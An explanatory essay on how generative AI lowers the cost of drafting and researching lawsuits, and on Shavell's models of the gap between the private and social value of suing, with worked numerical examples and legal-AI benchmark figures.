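# AI, cheaper lawsuits, and the gap between private and social incentives to sue

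## What a lawsuit costs and which of the costs AI lowers

A civil lawsuit is a demand, made through a court, that one party compensate another for a wrong or stop committing it. The party who sues is the plaintiff, and the party being sued is the defendant. A broken contract or a careless driver comes before a civil court only if the injured person decides that suing is worth the money and trouble. Economists have studied that decision for about fifty years and have found that a suit can leave the plaintiff better off and society worse off, or the reverse. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has made some parts of suing much cheaper, but it has done far less to lower the costs that a suit imposes on the defendant and the court.

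### The course of one claim

A driver who is hit by another motorist and has $20,000 in medical bills and lost wages would sue in state court, because federal courts hear disputes under federal law, or disputes between people from different states with more than $75,000 at stake. State and local courts handle over 90% of civil litigation, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026).

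The plaintiff's lawyer interviews her, gathers the facts, checks the law and drafts a complaint, the document that opens the case. In most state courts the complaint only has to tell the other side what the dispute is about; in federal court it must also allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. The defendant's lawyer, whom an insurer usually hires and pays in a car accident case, then files an answer that admits or denies each allegation, or asks the judge to dismiss the case. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then entitle the plaintiff to anything. A defendant who does not respond can lose by default judgment.

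If the claim survives, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. They send each other written questions, demand documents, hire experts and take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before any trial. They also negotiate, sometimes because the court orders them to. If they don't settle, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts. Any remaining claims go to trial, and the result may be appealed.

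Hannaford-Agor and Waters (2013) put prices on these stages in *Estimating the Cost of Civil Litigation*. In 2012, working for the National Center for State Courts, an American research body, they asked experienced trial lawyers how many hours each stage takes and what an hour costs. For a car-accident case, multiplying the median hours by the median rates and adding one expert witness at $5,000 gives the following bill for each side.

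| Stage | Hours of lawyers and paralegals | Cost per side |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case: interview, research, complaint or answer, early motions | 12.5 | $2,380 |
| Discovery | 42 | $8,700 |
| Settlement talks | 15 | $3,260 |
| Pretrial motions | 20 | $3,760 |
| Trial | 90 | $22,050 |
| After the judgment | 16.5 | $3,090 |
| Whole case | 196 | $43,240 |

A case that settles after discovery therefore costs each side about $14,300, a third of the cost of a case that goes through trial. The whole case costs about $18,000 at the 25th percentile and $109,000 at the 75th. Other disputes cost more, with medians of $88,000 for employment, $91,000 for contracts and $122,000 for professional malpractice. These figures are old and come from a select group of lawyers. Full members of the lawyers' society that took part had tried at least ten cases to a jury verdict, and many of them found it hard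 to picture a "typical" case. The proportions have probably changed less than the dollar amounts. In every type of case, trial took between a third and a half of the hours, and discovery took about a fifth to a quarter.

The costs of federal cases vary for similar reasons. The Federal Judicial Center's *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (2010), a survey of lawyers in cases that closed in late 2008, linked higher costs to larger stakes, longer cases, trials and both sides requesting electronic documents.

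The National Center for State Courts (2015) found that three-quarters of state-court judgments were for less than $5,200. Most such claims are too small to cover the cost of the lawyers in the table, so they either go through court quickly and cheaply or nobody brings them.

### Who pays, and when it pays to sue

A lawsuit costs the plaintiff *a* in legal expenses, the defendant *b*, and the court *k*, which is the cost of the judge, clerks and courtroom beyond what the plaintiff's filing fee covers. The two sides' costs, *a* and *b*, tend to be similar. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, cites figures for 2000 in which plaintiffs bore about 52% of the two sides' combined spending on tort cases, which include accidents and other injuries.

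Under the American rule each side pays its own lawyer, win or lose, though some statutes make an exception for plaintiffs who win. A plaintiff who thinks only of money then has a simple test. Let *L* be her loss, which is also what the court will award if she wins, and let *p* be her chance of winning. She sues if

*p* × *L* > *a*.

The difference, *p* × *L* − *a*, is the private value of the suit. Suppose the injured driver's case needs only a short hearing and costs each side $6,000. With a 70% chance of winning $20,000, her expected award is $14,000, so suing is worth $8,000 to her. With a 25% chance, her expected award is only $5,000, so she does not sue. She breaks even at a 30% chance, though a plaintiff who dislikes risk will want better odds. Her decision does not depend on *b* or *k*.

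The English rule makes the loser pay the winner's costs as well, or in practice a good part of them. Now a winning plaintiff keeps the whole award and a losing one owes *a* + *b*, so she sues if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × (*a* + *b*).

Under the English rule, the driver's break-even chance rises from 30% to 37.5%. The rule discourages doubtful claims but helps small claims that are very likely to win. Someone with an 80% chance of winning $5,000 would lose $2,000 on average by suing under the American rule and gain $1,600 under the English one. The English rule also weakens the effect of cheaper drafting. If AI cuts *a* from $6,000 to $2,000, the driver's break-even chance drops to 10% under the American rule but only to about 29% under the English rule, because a losing driver still pays the defendant's $6,000.

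Many injured people pay their lawyer a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever they recover, often a third, and nothing if they lose. The lawyer then decides in the client's place whether the case is worth bringing and, as Hannaford-Agor and Waters describe it, weighs the likely fee against the hours the case will take. A third of the driver's expected $14,000 is about $4,700, which does not cover $6,000 of work, so a lawyer would turn the case away even though the driver's expected recovery exceeds the cost of the work by $8,000. If AI cut the cost of the work to $4,000, the lawyer would take the case.

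The remaining option is to appear without a lawyer, which American courts call proceeding *pro se*. Courts read such filings generously, but people who represent themselves do worse than those with lawyers, even in similar cases in the same court, according to Shah and Levy. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models the choice between hiring a lawyer, going alone and dropping the matter. Going alone is less likely to succeed, and its burden is mostly the effort of drafting, which AI reduces.

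To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 70% of the time, while a person alone wins 30% of the time after putting in effort worth $1,500. People then drop claims worth less than $5,000, go alone with claims between $5,000 and $11,250, and hire a lawyer for anything larger. If AI cuts the effort to $600, people go alone with claims between $2,000 and $13,500. Those with claims below $5,000 are entrants, who would not have sued without AI, and those with claims above $11,250 are switchers, who would have sued with a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues hold the chances of winning fixed to isolate the effect of easier drafting, which leaves open whether AI also makes a lone plaintiff's case better or worse.

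### The work AI makes cheaper

A chatbot first helps a person learn that she has a claim, which she must know before any of these sums matter. Someone with a withheld deposit or a wrong entry on a credit report can describe the problem and get an explanation of the law at almost no cost. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that 23 models were worse at directing people to local services than at explaining the law, and met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for local referrals.

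The next cost is drafting the complaint. Shah and Levy point out that a federal complaint must explain why the court has jurisdiction, state a legal theory and give enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, which used to be prohibitively hard for most people. A chatbot can now write a passable complaint, list the relevant statutes and advise on procedure. The saving depends on how much writing and investigation a case needs at the outset. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Hours Expended by Attorneys, Paralegals and Expert Witnesses to Complete Litigation Tasks* (2013), the median employment dispute takes 40 hours to start, worth about $8,500 at the rates of the time, compared with 12.5 hours for a car accident case.

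AI models are strong on short legal research and reasoning questions. The best accuracy on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, was roughly 64% in early 2023 and 88.6% on Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard on October 1, 2026. On a harder research test that requires a complete answer, Zhang and colleagues report a rise from 48% to 55% between July and October 2026.

Document review, which fills much of discovery, calls for longer work across many files. The nearest measure is the Legal Agent Benchmark, released in May 2026 by the legal-software company Harvey, which tests whether a model can work through documents and spreadsheets to produce a finished piece of legal work. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) applies an all-pass standard, under which a task counts only if the model meets every criterion. The best score rose from about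 7% in May to about 25% in October, according to Zhang and colleagues. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* ranking of November 19, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 27%, at an average of $10.55 and 29 minutes per task.

These pass rates make the models look weaker than they are. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a version of the same test in July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 93.6% of the criteria but passed only 14.2% of the tasks, because it got something wrong or left something out in most of them. The best models now rarely make things up. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1* is 3 material hallucinations per 100 tasks.

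How much cheap drafting lowers *a* depends on whether the plaintiff has a lawyer. A lawyer who gets nine-tenths of a document for ten dollars still has to check it and find what is missing, so the cost of checking remains. A plaintiff without a lawyer saves more because she would not have paid for that checking, but she also files the draft with its mistakes uncorrected.

Of these tasks, predicting the result is the one for which there is the least direct evidence of how well AI performs. A cheap and accurate forecast would change *p* in the plaintiff's test, not *a*, and could discourage hopeless suits as easily as it encourages good ones. A high mark for a finished document is little evidence that the same model can forecast what a judge or jury will do with it.

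### The costs that stay

The filing fee is the same no matter who wrote the complaint. For three years a federal civil suit cost $405 to file, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Court Fee Schedule* divides into a $350 fee and a $55 administrative fee. The administrative fee rose to $61 on December 1, 2026, under the Judicial Conference's *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*, bringing the total to $411. Shah and Levy put the old federal fee at about double the median state court fee. Courts can let poor plaintiffs file without paying in advance, and U.S. Courts' *District Court Miscellaneous Fee Schedule* exempts them from the administrative fee.

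The plaintiff or her lawyer must also attend hearings and depositions, and the plaintiff loses working days. Witnesses must come in person, for which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana lists an attendance fee of $40, and experts charge far more. In the 2012 survey, the median malpractice case needed three experts on each side at $11,000 per expert. Only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships, and it has added few for decades, so drafting a complaint faster does not shorten the wait for a judge.

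AI lowers the cost of starting a lawsuit by a larger proportion than the cost of finishing one, because it helps most with paperwork, which comes early. Suppose it halved the professional hours listed in the car-accident table for starting the case, discovery and pretrial motions. The bill for starting the case would fall by half, from $2,380 to $1,190, while the bill for taking it through trial would fall by 16%.

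The driver with a 25% chance of winning $20,000 did not sue when it would have cost her $6,000. If AI brings her cost down to $2,000, the suit is worth $3,000 to her and she files. The defendant still spends $6,000 to answer it, and the court spends *k*. The suit may also benefit society, because people take more care when they expect victims to sue. Its social value is the harm this prevents, less the cost of the extra care and everyone's legal costs, and the gap is the private value minus the social value. When the plaintiff's cost falls, does the gap grow for suits that people would have brought anyway? And how many of the suits that people bring only because of the lower cost have negative social value?

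## The private value and the social value of a lawsuit

The social value of the injured driver's suit is harder to see than its private value, because the suit cannot undo the accident. The damages only move money from one driver to the other, and the legal work costs them both money. Any benefit to society has to come from other accidents that the prospect of being sued prevents.

*The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* (Shavell 1981, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1982) uses a small model to compare the private and social value of a lawsuit. According to *The Social versus Private Incentive to Sue* (Miceli 2008), it was the first explicit comparison of the two.

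### Shavell's model

In this model, potential injurers can spend money on a precaution that makes accidents less likely, and potential victims bear the loss when an accident happens. Injurers are strictly liable, so they must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. A victim who sues always wins and receives exactly her loss. Everyone is risk-neutral, every suit goes to trial, and the courts cost nothing to run. The table gives the symbols and their values in Shavell's two examples.

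| Symbol | Meaning | The $1,000 loss | The $100 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | Victim's loss, and the damages if she sues | $1,000 | $100 |
| *p* | Chance of an accident without the precaution | 20% | 10% |
| *q* | Chance of an accident with the precaution | 10% | 1% |
| *x* | Cost of the precaution | $50 | $1 |
| *a* | Plaintiff's legal cost | $300 | $125 |
| *b* | Defendant's legal cost | $300 | $125 |

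Here *p* is the chance of an accident, whereas in the driver's test it was her chance of winning, which Shavell sets at 100%.

He considers only precautions that would be worth taking if lawyers were free, meaning that

*x* + *q* × *L* < *p* × *L*.

The left side is the cost of the precaution plus the cost of the accidents that happen anyway, and the right side is the cost of accidents when nobody takes the precaution. If the inequality did not hold, using lawsuits to change behavior would be pointless.

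After an accident, the victim faces the same choice as the driver, except that she is sure to win. She sues if

*a* < *L*.

The injurer decides first, so he considers whether victims will sue. If they will, an accident costs him *L* + *b*, the damages plus his own legal fees. He expects to pay *x* + *q* × (*L* + *b*) with the precaution and *p* × (*L* + *b*) without it. He takes the precaution because it costs less than the harm it prevents and also reduces his expected legal fees. If victims won't sue, an accident costs him nothing, so he doesn't take it.

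Social cost is the total that everyone bears for precautions, accidents and legal work. When victims sue, it comes to this much for each injurer:

*x* + *q* × *L* + *q* × (*a* + *b*).

When they don't, it is just the cost of the accidents, *p* × *L*. Suits are socially worthwhile if the first total is smaller than the second. Moving the legal costs to one side gives

*q* × (*a* + *b*) < (*p* − *q*) × *L* − *x*.

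The left side is the expected legal bill for each injurer, who has an accident, and so a suit, with probability *q*. The right side is the harm prevented, less the cost of the precaution. Dividing both sides by *q* turns this into a condition on a single suit:

*a* + *b* < *D*, where *D* = (1/*q*) × [(*p* − *q*) × *L* − *x*].

*D* is the deterrence benefit per suit. The formula divides by *q* because accidents that never happen produce no lawsuits. If a precaution prevents nine accidents for every one that still occurs, society pays for one suit and avoids nine accidents.

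*D* is an average over many suits. A victim sues after her accident has happened, and her suit alone changes almost nothing. As Shavell put it in his later treatment of litigation, each suit contributes to a general impression among potential injurers that victims sue.

### One suit too many and one too few

In the example with the $1,000 loss, a victim spends $300 to collect $1,000, so she gains $700 by suing. An injurer without the precaution faces a 20% chance of paying $1,300 in damages and legal fees, an average of $260. With the precaution he expects to pay $180, including its price, so he takes it. The social cost per injurer is then $210, made up of $50 for the precaution, $100 for the accidents that still happen and $60 for lawyers. If nobody could sue, nobody would take the precaution, and the social cost would be $200, all from accidents.

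*D* is $500 per suit, and each suit uses $600 of legal work. Suits therefore make things worse, even though they prevent half the accidents through a precaution that is well worth its price.

When the loss is $100, a victim would have to spend $125 to collect it, so no one sues. Injurers therefore don't spend the $1 on precautions, and accidents cost an average of $10 per injurer. If victims did sue, injurers would spend the $1, the remaining accidents would cost another $1, and legal costs would average $2.50 (a 1% chance of spending $250). The social cost per injurer would fall from $10 to $4.50.

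Spending $250 on lawyers to fight over $100 could be worthwhile for society. Among 1,000 injurers, ten suits costing $2,500 and precautions costing $1,000 would prevent 90 accidents and $9,000 of harm. Subtracting the cost of precautions leaves $8,000, so *D* is $800 per suit, more than three times the legal cost. But each victim considers only her own $100, so it is in her interest not to sue.

### What the plaintiff leaves out

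An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, traces the whole gap between private and social incentives to sue to two externalities. The negative one is the legal cost that a plaintiff causes other people to bear, and the positive one is deterrence, which protects strangers but earns the plaintiff nothing.

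The courts' cost belongs with the negative externality. Shavell mentioned it only in a footnote in 1982 and brought it fully into the model in *The Level of Litigation* (1999). With *k* for the court, suits are worthwhile if *a* + *b* + *k* is less than *D*. The private value of a suit is *L* − *a*, its social value is *D* − *a* − *b* − *k*, and subtracting one from the other leaves

gap = (*b* + *k*) + (*L* − *D*).

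The first bracket, the cost to the defendant and the court, always pushes toward too much suing. The second pushes toward too much suing when the plaintiff's award is larger than the deterrence benefit, and toward too little when it is smaller. The plaintiff's own cost *a* drops out because it counts equally in the private and social values. The gap is $800 in the example with the $1,000 loss and −$575 in the example with the $100 loss.

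A suit with a positive gap can still benefit society. For example, a suit worth $5,000 to the plaintiff and $1,000 to society has a gap of $4,000, but society still gains when she brings it. The gap is a problem when the two values have opposite signs, because people then bring suits that harm society on balance or don't pursue suits that would benefit it.

For real lawsuits, deterrence is much harder to estimate than costs. Plaintiffs bear about half of what the two sides spend on tort cases, so they ignore roughly the other half, plus the court's costs. Shavell estimates in *The Level of Litigation* that delivering a dollar to a victim costs about a dollar in litigation and related expenses. Deterrence would have to be considerable to justify that expense.

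Suppose the driver is sure to win her $20,000 and each side spends $6,000. Her suit is worth its cost to society only if *D* exceeds $12,000 plus whatever the court spends. Even if careful driving cost nothing, the threat of lawsuits would have to prevent at least three such accidents for every five that still happen.

Shavell doubts that liability does much for road safety. Drivers already have reason to avoid crashes, since they could be hurt, fined or prosecuted, and liability insurance weakens the threat of a suit. Studies of the effect have had mixed results. Yet car accidents account for at least half of all tort litigation. He has similar doubts about product liability, because a firm that injures its customers loses business whether or not they sue. That argument is weaker where customers cannot find out which products are dangerous.

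Some kinds of harm probably attract too few suits. A firm may know that each of its customers loses too little to make a claim worthwhile, or would struggle to prove the loss, even though the firm could prevent most of the damage at modest expense. The example with the $100 loss is a case of this kind.

### Losses and precautions that vary

The 1982 model has a single precaution and a single size of loss. In practice, injurers can usually choose how much care to take, and victims lose different amounts, so the result may depend on these simplifications.

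In *The Level of Litigation*, Shavell models injurers who choose how much to spend on care. A suit costs the victim $5,000, the injurer $8,000 and the court $3,000, and an injurer who takes no care has a 5% chance of causing an accident. In one version, it takes $250 of care to halve the risk, and suits are socially worthwhile only for harms above $22,888, assuming that injurers take the ideal amount of care. In the other version, $1 halves the risk, and suits are socially worthwhile for any harm above $1,151. In both versions, victims sue whenever they have lost more than $5,000. So there are too many suits in the first version, for harms between $5,000 and $22,888, and too few in the second, for harms between $1,151 and $5,000.

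Suits that should not happen can be very wasteful. In the version with ineffective care, a victim who loses $7,000 sues and keeps $2,000. Expecting suits, injurers each spend $183 on care, which lowers the risk to 2.9% and prevents about $148 of expected harm. They spend more than the harm they prevent because they also want to avoid their own $8,000 legal bill. Social cost is $848 per injurer with suits and $350 without them.

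Miceli varies the losses instead, spreading them evenly between nothing and $1,000. Filing costs the plaintiff $50 and a trial costs each side $300, so the 65% of victims who lost at least $350 sue. When care is less effective, the threat of suits produces a net deterrence benefit of 56 cents per injurer at a legal cost of 67 cents. When care is more effective, the benefit is $1.18 and the legal cost is 33 cents. The same 65% of victims sue in both cases, so we can't tell from the share who sue whether the benefit of the suits exceeds their legal cost.

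Shavell's conclusion that either everyone should sue or no one should depends on all losses being alike. When losses differ, suits can be worthwhile overall even if the last few cost more than they add, so a favorable average does not show that society would gain from more suits.

Injurers take the wrong amount of care even when the right people sue. A defendant under strict liability pays for the harm and his own lawyer but not for the plaintiff's lawyer or the court, so he bears less than the full cost of an accident. *The Welfare Implications of Costly Litigation in the Theory of Liability* (1986) concludes more broadly that making injurers pay exactly the harm they cause generally leads to the wrong level of care and too much spending on litigation. But the defendant's own legal bill gives him more reason to be careful. Hylton (2002), in *Welfare Implications of Costly Litigation under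 Strict Liability*, gives conditions under which more expensive litigation increases precaution and makes society better off.

### Loser pays, negligence and court error

Replies to Shavell soon appeared in the same journal. Menell (1983), in *A Note on Private versus Social Incentives to Sue*, and Louis Kaplow, in *Private versus Social Costs in Bringing Suit* (1986), also compared private and social incentives. Rose-Ackerman and Geistfeld (1987) commented on all three articles in *The Divergence between Social and Private Incentives to Sue*. Shavell later described these articles as extensions of his own. He noted that they gave little attention to correcting the mismatch between private and social incentives and did not ask how much care injurers should take when suits are costly. He addressed both questions in 1999 and still found that there could be too many suits or too few.

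Rose-Ackerman and Geistfeld's result concerns the English, loser-pays rule. Katz (1998), in *Indemnity of Legal Fees*, explains how it works when courts never make mistakes. Under the American rule, a victim whose loss is smaller than her legal cost does not sue, and the injurer does not pay for that harm. Under the English rule, a victim who is sure to win pays nothing to sue, so she sues over any loss, and injurers have to take into account all the harm they cause.

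The other change to the model replaces strict liability with negligence, under which an injurer pays only if he took less care than the law requires. Suppose again that courts never err and that victims can tell whether an injurer was careful. Victims then do not sue careful injurers, because they would lose. The threat of a suit leads injurers to take care without the expense of an actual suit. Shavell concludes that such a system could never produce too many suits.

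Applying these rules to the two examples gives the following social cost per injurer. The precaution counts as the care that the law requires.

| Rule, with courts that never err | The $1,000 loss | The $100 loss |
|---|---|---|
| No right to sue | $200 | $10 |
| Strict liability, each side pays its own costs | $210 | $10 |
| Strict liability, loser pays | $210 | $4.50 |
| Negligence, each side pays its own costs | $150 | $10 |
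| Negligence, loser pays | $150 | $2 |

The English rule solves the problem of too few suits but not the problem of too many, because the victim of a $1,000 loss sues with or without it. A negligence rule removes the wasteful suits but does not help the victim of a $100 loss, who would not spend $125 to sue even a careless injurer. Only the two rules together achieve the full benefit of the precaution in both examples, and they do so without any lawsuits.

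Katz adds that this good outcome depends on the deserving side always winning. Suppose the victim of a $100 loss has a 70% chance of winning under the English rule. She expects to collect $70 and pay $75 in costs, so she doesn't sue, and injurers go back to taking no precaution. Mistakes also undermine the negligence rule, because victims sue careful injurers in the hope of a wrong verdict or because they can't tell who was careful. Miceli points out that a negligence trial also tends to cost more than one under strict liability, since the plaintiff has to prove fault as well.

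Under negligence, Shavell's argument that there can be too many suits is weaker, but his argument that there can be too few still holds in full. He accepts this, judging that the excess of suits is probably worse under strict liability.

The model fits contracts least well. People who sign a contract can agree beforehand on what counts as a breach, or send disputes to a cheap arbitrator, and Shavell expects them to choose terms that keep their joint losses and legal costs low. If they do, the private and social incentives to sue roughly coincide, apart from the cost to the court. He concedes that many contracts are not detailed enough for this. Katz's discussion of standard forms raises another difficulty. A tenant or customer may never notice a term about legal costs, or may not want to look like someone who expects a dispute.

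### Compensation, precedent and fairness

In Shavell's model, lawsuits benefit society only by making people more careful. Many lawyers would say their main purpose is to compensate victims, and counting that benefit could change the conclusion that there are too many suits. In the example with the $1,000 loss, each suit costs $100 more than its deterrence benefit. If society gained more than ten cents from every dollar that reached an injured person, those suits would be worthwhile.

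Shavell replies that insurance compensates people far more cheaply than courts do. That is a good answer for the driver's medical bills but a poor one for a tenant whose landlord has kept the deposit, because few people carry insurance against their landlords. Shavell allows elsewhere that compensation may count as a social benefit where insurance is unavailable. If it does, private and social incentives still diverge, since a plaintiff ignores what she costs the defendant and the court, but *D* understates the social value of suits over uninsured losses.

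Precedent is another reason to think there are too few suits. A judge's ruling can settle the law for thousands of people outside the case, but the plaintiff who paid for it gets nothing from them. Katz lists effects that support the opposite conclusion, such as crowded courts and delays in other people's cases.

Some writers think this kind of arithmetic misses the purpose of courts. A post on the blog Baseline Scenario, discussing Alexandra Lahav's book *In Praise of Litigation*, argues that a focus on cost overlooks the role of lawsuits in a democracy. Shavell's analysis can accommodate some of this, since he counts the reinforcement of social values among the benefits that litigants ignore. It cannot accommodate the view that a wronged person has a right to be heard whatever the cost. Someone who holds that view can accept every number in the two examples and still deny that a suit with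 negative social value is excessive.

Lawsuits can also cause a harm that the 1982 model leaves out. Kaplow's *Optimal Design of Private Litigation* (2017) allows for courts that make mistakes and for people who avoid harmless acts because they fear being sued. A doctor who turns away difficult patients out of this fear prevents no wrong, and the patients lose their treatment. The plaintiffs whose suits caused the fear have no more reason to consider that loss than to consider the defendant's legal bill.

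## What a fall in cost does to the gap

Cheaper drafting does not change the gap on a suit that someone would have brought anyway. When AI cuts the injured driver's cost from $6,000 to $2,000, her suit becomes worth $4,000 more to her. It also becomes worth $4,000 more to society, because it uses $4,000 less of her lawyer's time. The gap, (*L* − *a*) − (*D* − *a* − *b* − *k*), therefore stays at *L* + *b* + *k* − *D*. A fall in *a* does, however, change which suits people bring.

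The defendant's and the court's costs do change the gap. If AI saves the defendant's lawyer $1,000 of work, the gap falls by $1,000, because society gains and the plaintiff doesn't. If a long machine-drafted complaint costs $1,000 more to answer, the gap rises by $1,000. Where the gap is already negative, a cheaper defense makes it more negative, because the suit becomes worth more to society but not to the plaintiff.

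All of this is arithmetic from Shavell's model, in which the plaintiff is certain to win and nobody settles.

The gap can also be read as a range of costs. Victims sue when *a* is below *L*, suits are worthwhile when *a* is below *D* − *b* − *k*, and the gap is the distance between those two limits. In the example with the $1,000 loss, victims sue at any cost below $1,000, but suits are worthwhile only below $200, so suits are wasteful across the $800 range in between. In the example with the $100 loss, suits would be worthwhile at any cost below $675, but victims sue only below $100, so worthwhile suits are missing over a range of $575. Cheaper drafting lowers *a* without changing either limit, so whether it helps depends on where *a* started and how far it falls.

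### Three cuts in the plaintiff's cost

The cases below leave out the court's cost, so *k* is zero.

In the example with the $1,000 loss, suits at $300 a side raised social cost from $200 per injurer to $210. Suppose AI cuts the plaintiff's cost to $50 while the defendant still pays $300. Victims still sue, and injurers take the same precaution because an accident still costs them $1,300. But each suit takes $250 less legal work. One injurer in ten has an accident, so social cost falls by $25 per injurer, to $185. Without suits it would be $200, so suits now lower social cost.

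A rise in the defendant's costs can reverse this. Each suit brings $500 of deterrence and costs the plaintiff $50, so society is again worse off than it would be without lawsuits once the defendant spends more than $450. That happens if the defendant's costs rise by more than $150, even though the plaintiff has saved $250.

In the example with the $100 loss, a suit cost the victim $125, so nobody sued, and accidents cost $10 per injurer. If AI cuts the victim's cost to $25, the victim gains $75 by suing. Each injurer then spends $1 on the precaution, the remaining accidents cost $1 per injurer, and legal costs average $1.50 per injurer (a 1% chance of spending $150). Social cost falls from $10 to $3.50 per injurer.

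Now suppose the precaution costs 50 cents and lowers the chance of an accident only from 10% to 9%. The loss is still $100, and the plaintiff's cost again falls from $125 to $25. Leaving legal costs aside, the precaution is still worth taking, because it prevents $1 of expected harm. Once victims can sue for $25, they do, and injurers take the precaution. The social cost per injurer then rises from $10 to $23. That $23 is 50 cents for the precaution, $9 for accidents and $13.50 for legal work (a 9% chance of spending $150).

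| | $1,000 loss | $100 loss, precaution works well | $100 loss, precaution hardly works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's cost, before and after | $300, $50 | $125, $25 | $125, $25 |
| Do victims sue, before and after? | Yes, yes | No, yes | No, yes |
| Deterrence benefit per suit, *D* | $500 | $800 | $6 |
| Private value of a suit, after | $950 | $75 | $75 |
| Social value of a suit, after | $150 | $650 | −$144 |
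| Gap, before and after | $800 | −$575 | $219 |
| Social cost per injurer, before | $210 | $10 | $10 |
| Social cost per injurer, after | $185 | $3.50 | $23 |

A victim who has lost $100 cannot tell whether the precaution works, and she sues because she can recover the loss for $25. The number of suits is also a poor guide and may mislead, because a less effective precaution leaves more accidents to sue over. After the cut, 1,000 injurers face ten suits when the precaution works well and 90 when it hardly works.

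No further saving for the plaintiff would make the suits over the hard-to-prevent loss socially worthwhile. The defendant spends $125 on each, and each brings less than $6 of deterrence, so social cost would be $20.75 even if suing were free for the plaintiff. Shavell lists low legal expenses for plaintiffs among the things that make wasteful suits more likely when the defendant's cost alone exceeds *D*, as it does here.

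### Savings, new suits and precautions

A fall in the plaintiff's cost affects total welfare in three ways. It saves money on suits that people would have brought anyway, which is always a gain. It leads to new suits, each of which costs the plaintiff, the defendant and the court something. And it changes how much care injurers take, because they now expect more of their victims to sue.

With the $1,000 loss, the whole benefit came from savings on existing suits. With the $100 losses there were no existing suits, so the net effect depended on whether the extra care was worth the new legal work.

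A government subsidy would have no effect of the first kind, because it wouldn't make the legal work itself cheaper. If the state paid $100 of each plaintiff's bill in the two examples with the $100 loss, victims would sue just as they do when AI cuts the bill by $100. But social cost would be higher than with AI, at $4.50 instead of $3.50 where the precaution works well, and $32 instead of $23 where it hardly works.

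All three effects appear together only when victims lose different amounts, so that some already sue and others don't. In Miceli's example, losses are spread evenly up to $1,000. The table uses the version in which care is less effective, keeps the defendant's cost at $300 and varies the plaintiff's cost from its original $350.

| Plaintiff's cost | Victims who sue | Care per injurer | Accidents per million injurers | Social cost per injurer |
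|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or more | None | $0 | 5,000 | $2.50 |
| $800 | 20% | $0.18 | 4,167 | $3.18 |
| $500 | 50% | $0.97 | 1,905 | $2.68 |
| $350 | 65% | $1.15 | 1,578 | $2.61 |
| $100 | 90% | $1.34 | 1,307 | $2.47 |

Accidents fall each time suing gets cheaper, but social cost rises before it falls, so a modest saving can leave society worse off than no saving. When suing costs $800, only the victims with the largest losses sue, their suits are expensive, and the threat is too weak to make injurers much more careful. Social cost falls as suing gets cheaper from there, but it stays above its level without lawsuits until the plaintiff's cost is about $150, and further savings can bring it below that level.

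Suppose a victim's cost of suing falls from $350 to $100 in a population with a million injurers. About 1,026 victims were already suing, and they save $250 each, or $256,000 in total. About 394 more victims, with losses between $100 and $350, now sue. Each of their suits costs the two sides $400, which adds $158,000. Injurers respond by spending $188,000 more on care and have 271 fewer accidents, which saves $233,000 in losses and legal bills. Society's net gain is $143,000. The size of each effect depends a little on the order in which they are counted, but the total doesn't.

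The new suits cost $158,000, and the extra care they lead to is worth only $45,000 after subtracting the cost of that care. Society still gains overall because the people who were already suing save more than the difference. In a field where few people sue now, there would be little savings to offset the loss from the same new suits.

The extra care is probably worth something, because injurers under strict liability already take too little. They ignore the legal costs of victims who sue and, as Miceli adds, the losses of victims who don't. Cheaper suits reduce both. In Shavell's example, the harm is $10,000, the plaintiff spends $3,000 and the state spends $1,000. The injurer should pay $14,000 on top of his own legal fees, but damages are only $10,000. If the plaintiff's cost falls to $1,000, the injurer should pay $12,000, and the shortfall drops from $4,000 to $2,000.

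Cheaper defense has the opposite effect, because injurers are careful partly to avoid legal bills. Suppose that in Miceli's example the plaintiff's cost is already $100, and AI then cuts the defendant's cost from $300 to $100. Accidents rise from 1,307 to 1,709 per million injurers. Social cost still falls, from $2.47 to $2.24, because the savings on legal work exceed the harm from the extra accidents. A narrower gap can therefore benefit society even when accidents increase.

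### Entrants and switchers

When someone uses a chatbot to sue without a lawyer, whether that adds a new suit depends on what she would have done otherwise. Zhang and colleagues use two cut-offs to model the choice between hiring a lawyer, going alone and giving up.

Let *v* be what a claim is worth if it succeeds. A lawyer charges a fee *f* and wins with probability *w*. A person alone puts in effort worth *e* and wins with a smaller probability *s*. Hiring the lawyer is worth *w* × *v* − *f*, going alone is worth *s* × *v* − *e*, and giving up is worth nothing. Going alone beats both alternatives when

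*e* / *s* < *v* < (*f* − *e*) / (*w* − *s*).

Below the bottom cut-off, the expected award is worth less than the effort. Above the top one, the stakes are high enough that the lawyer's better odds are worth the fee. AI lowers *e*, which lowers the bottom cut-off and raises the top one.

With the figures used earlier (a $6,000 fee, a 70% chance of winning with a lawyer and 30% without), each dollar of effort saved lowers the bottom cut-off by $3.33 and raises the top one by $2.50. So when effort falls from $1,500 to $600, the entrants are people with claims between $2,000 and $5,000, and the switchers are people with claims between $11,250 and $13,500.

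Only entrants raise the number of suits. Everyone whose claim is above the bottom cut-off sues, and the top cut-off only separates those who hire lawyers from those who don't. When a switcher files alone, the courts record one more self-represented case and one fewer represented case.

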